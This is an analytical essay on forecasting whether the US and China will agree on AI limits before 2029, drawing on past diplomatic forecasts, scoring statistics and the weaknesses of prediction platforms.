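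A forecaster of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could have looked too cautious or too hopeful, depending on the deadline chosen. Negotiators reached an interim deal in November 2013 and aimed to finish by July 2014. They missed that date and a second one in November 2014 before concluding the deal in July 2015. A forecaster who gave an 80 per cent chance of a final deal by 1 July 2015 would have looked too hopeful, while one who gave a 20 per cent chance of a deal by 1 August would have looked too cautious.

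The extension of New START in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, depended on the American election, which was outside the talks. Trump's administration had demanded other terms, and Joe Biden agreed to a five-year extension within days of taking office. Anyone forecasting the extension a year earlier would mostly have been forecasting the election. An AI agreement before 2029 involves less of that uncertainty, because Trump will be president for the whole period. But anyone who concluded from 2021 that Washington and Moscow extend arms limits at the last minute would have been wrong in February 2026, when the treaty's limits expired.

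US-China trade talks in 2025 moved faster than forecasters expected. Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025) opened on 30 May, and its 25 forecasters gave a 51 per cent chance of an agreement on tariffs or export controls before 25 July. The two governments reached one by 11 June. A joint statement would also have counted, and the two countries had issued one less than three weeks before the question opened. This suggests that forecasters can underestimate how quickly Trump and Xi's officials produce a text once talks are under way, but the two sides have not yet begun talks on an AI limit.

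For AI itself, the only resolved case is Metaculus's question on whether the United States and China would be party to an AI regulation treaty by the start of 2025. It opened on 12 March 2024, less than ten months before the deadline, and resolved to no. The forecasters' combined score was 98.2, on a scale where a 50 per cent forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so on average they gave a treaty about a 1.2 per cent chance. That was a sensible forecast, but a constant forecast of 5 per cent would also have scored well, at about 93.

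### What one outcome can show

If the US and China reach no agreement before 2029, that result will barely help to show which of two low forecasts was better. Suppose one forecaster gives an agreement a 9 per cent chance and another gives it 3 per cent. Someone who thought each equally likely to be right should favour the second if no agreement comes, but only by 51.6 to 48.4, because the forecasters had given that result chances of 91 and 97 per cent. If an agreement does come, the first forecaster becomes three times as likely as the second to have been right. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about nuclear war, since its absence from 1997 to 2022 is compatible with a 5 per cent annual risk and good luck, or with a risk a billion times smaller.

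Telling the two forecasters apart takes many questions. The table shows each forecaster's Brier score for a single question, assuming that each event has a true probability of 9 per cent.

| | Says 9% | Says 3% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.8281 | 0.9409 | 0.1128 |
| It does not happen | 0.0081 | 0.0009 | −0.0072 |

The forecaster who says 3 per cent does slightly better 91 per cent of the time and much worse the other 9 per cent. On average the forecaster who says 9 per cent is ahead by

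0.09 × 0.1128 − 0.91 × 0.0072 = 0.0036

The difference varies a great deal from one question to the next, with a standard deviation of

0.12 × √(0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 0.0343

The standard error, the usual measure of how far an average may stray by chance, is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, n. For the average lead to equal two standard errors,

n = (2 × 0.0343 / 0.0036)² ≈ 364

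Telling the two forecasters apart therefore takes about 360 independent questions, and even then there is roughly an even chance that the measured lead will be less than two standard errors. The general formula for the number of questions is 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the true chance and d is the difference between p and the worse forecaster's estimate. It takes about 110 questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 20 per cent from one who says 9 per cent, and about 14 if the worse forecaster says 40 per cent, though the calculation is crude with so few questions.

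Track records can show that a forecaster regularly says 40 per cent about events that happen 9 per cent of the time, but they can hardly distinguish a 9 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one. Nobody has 360 independent questions on US-China agreements to test forecasters on, and a breakdown of the trade truce would affect the answers to most such questions at once.

### Weaknesses of the AI questions

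The small number of forecasters matters less than the possibility that they share the same mistake. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging more people's forecasts improves accuracy, but each additional person helps less. People who choose to answer questions about AI treaties probably think about AI risk more than most diplomats do, so they may overestimate how much governments share their concern, and adding more people like them would not correct this.

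The method of combining forecasts also affects the result. The Good Judgment Project pushed its averages closer to 0 or 100 per cent, on the theory that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, for example, would lower a forecast of 9 per cent to 3 per cent. Experts dispute whether such adjustments help, and one told AI Impacts that newer data made their success in the tournament look like a fluke.

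A forecast can also stay in place long after the forecaster has stopped following the subject. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but that helps only if people return to update theirs. Some of the forecasts behind June's 9 per cent may date from before the Beijing summit.

Forecasters also have little to gain from accuracy on distant questions. Muehlhauser found weak or unclear incentives in most of the long-range exercises he examined. In March 2026, the price on Manifold implied a 23 per cent chance of a moratorium on frontier AI before 2034. A trader who was certain that none would come could have bet against it, but would have gained only about 30 per cent in play money after nearly eight years, or 3.4 per cent a year. Shorter bets would usually return more, so a price that is too high can persist. This probably pushes up estimates of unlikely, distant events.

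The treaty forecasts for different dates do not fit together well either. In July 2025, Metaculus users gave a 19 per cent chance that both countries would be party to an AI treaty by 2030, 30 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2040. At a constant yearly chance, 19 per cent by 2030 would imply about 49 per cent by 2040, while 40 per cent by 2040 would imply only about 15 per cent by 2030. The forecasters may have thought that the yearly chance would be highest in the next few years. But Tetlock and colleagues found that people usually raise their estimates too little as the period grows, so the mismatch may come from that error instead.

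Even after 2028, people may disagree about whether an agreement happened. If Trump announced a limit on AI and Beijing's account mentioned only closer coordination, whoever resolved the question would have to choose which government to believe. Such a ruling matters little in a large study, but it decides the result for someone interested in a single question. When Tetlock and colleagues changed the answer on the disputed border between China and India, the average 25-year score for border forecasts rose only from 0.15 to 0.17.

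### If AI advances faster than forecasters expect

A forecast of an AI agreement also depends on what AI will be able to do by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. If people forecasting an agreement make the same mistake, their estimates could be too high or too low.

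Faster progress would probably bring more serious incidents and more fear of a catastrophe, which would raise the chance of an agreement. But it would also increase the gains from racing or cheating and make a training ceiling harder to maintain. The response to rapid progress in 2026 was partly cooperative (an incident channel) and partly competitive (tighter American chip controls).

Underestimating AI progress probably means slightly underestimating the chance of a short political commitment, such as a joint promise not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, because frightened leaders could make one quickly. It may not change the chance of a verified ceiling on training, since the difficulty and temptation added by faster progress may cancel out the added fear. Overall, the error is a reason to put the chance of some formal limit somewhat higher, but not to assume that faster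 progress will lead to one.

### A range around 9 per cent

Adjusting June's forecast of 9 per cent for the shorter time left gives between 7 and 9 per cent. At five years, forecasters gave nuclear proliferation roughly twice the chance that the results supported, and a similar error here would reduce the 7 per cent to between 3 and 4. The most hopeful of the comparable Metaculus forecasts, on both countries signing an AI treaty, implies about 13 per cent for the remaining 25 months. If that forecast is too low by the same proportion as the five-year border forecasts, the figure rises to about 19 per cent.

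A range of 3 to 20 per cent is therefore defensible. It is a judgement about how wrong such forecasts tend to be, since there are too few cases to calculate it statistically. Given the single-digit estimate, anyone who gives a formal limit an even chance should have strong evidence that Trump and Xi already want one. The estimate is a much weaker reason to prefer 9 per cent to 5 or 12, and specific evidence about the two governments can reasonably move a forecast by that much.
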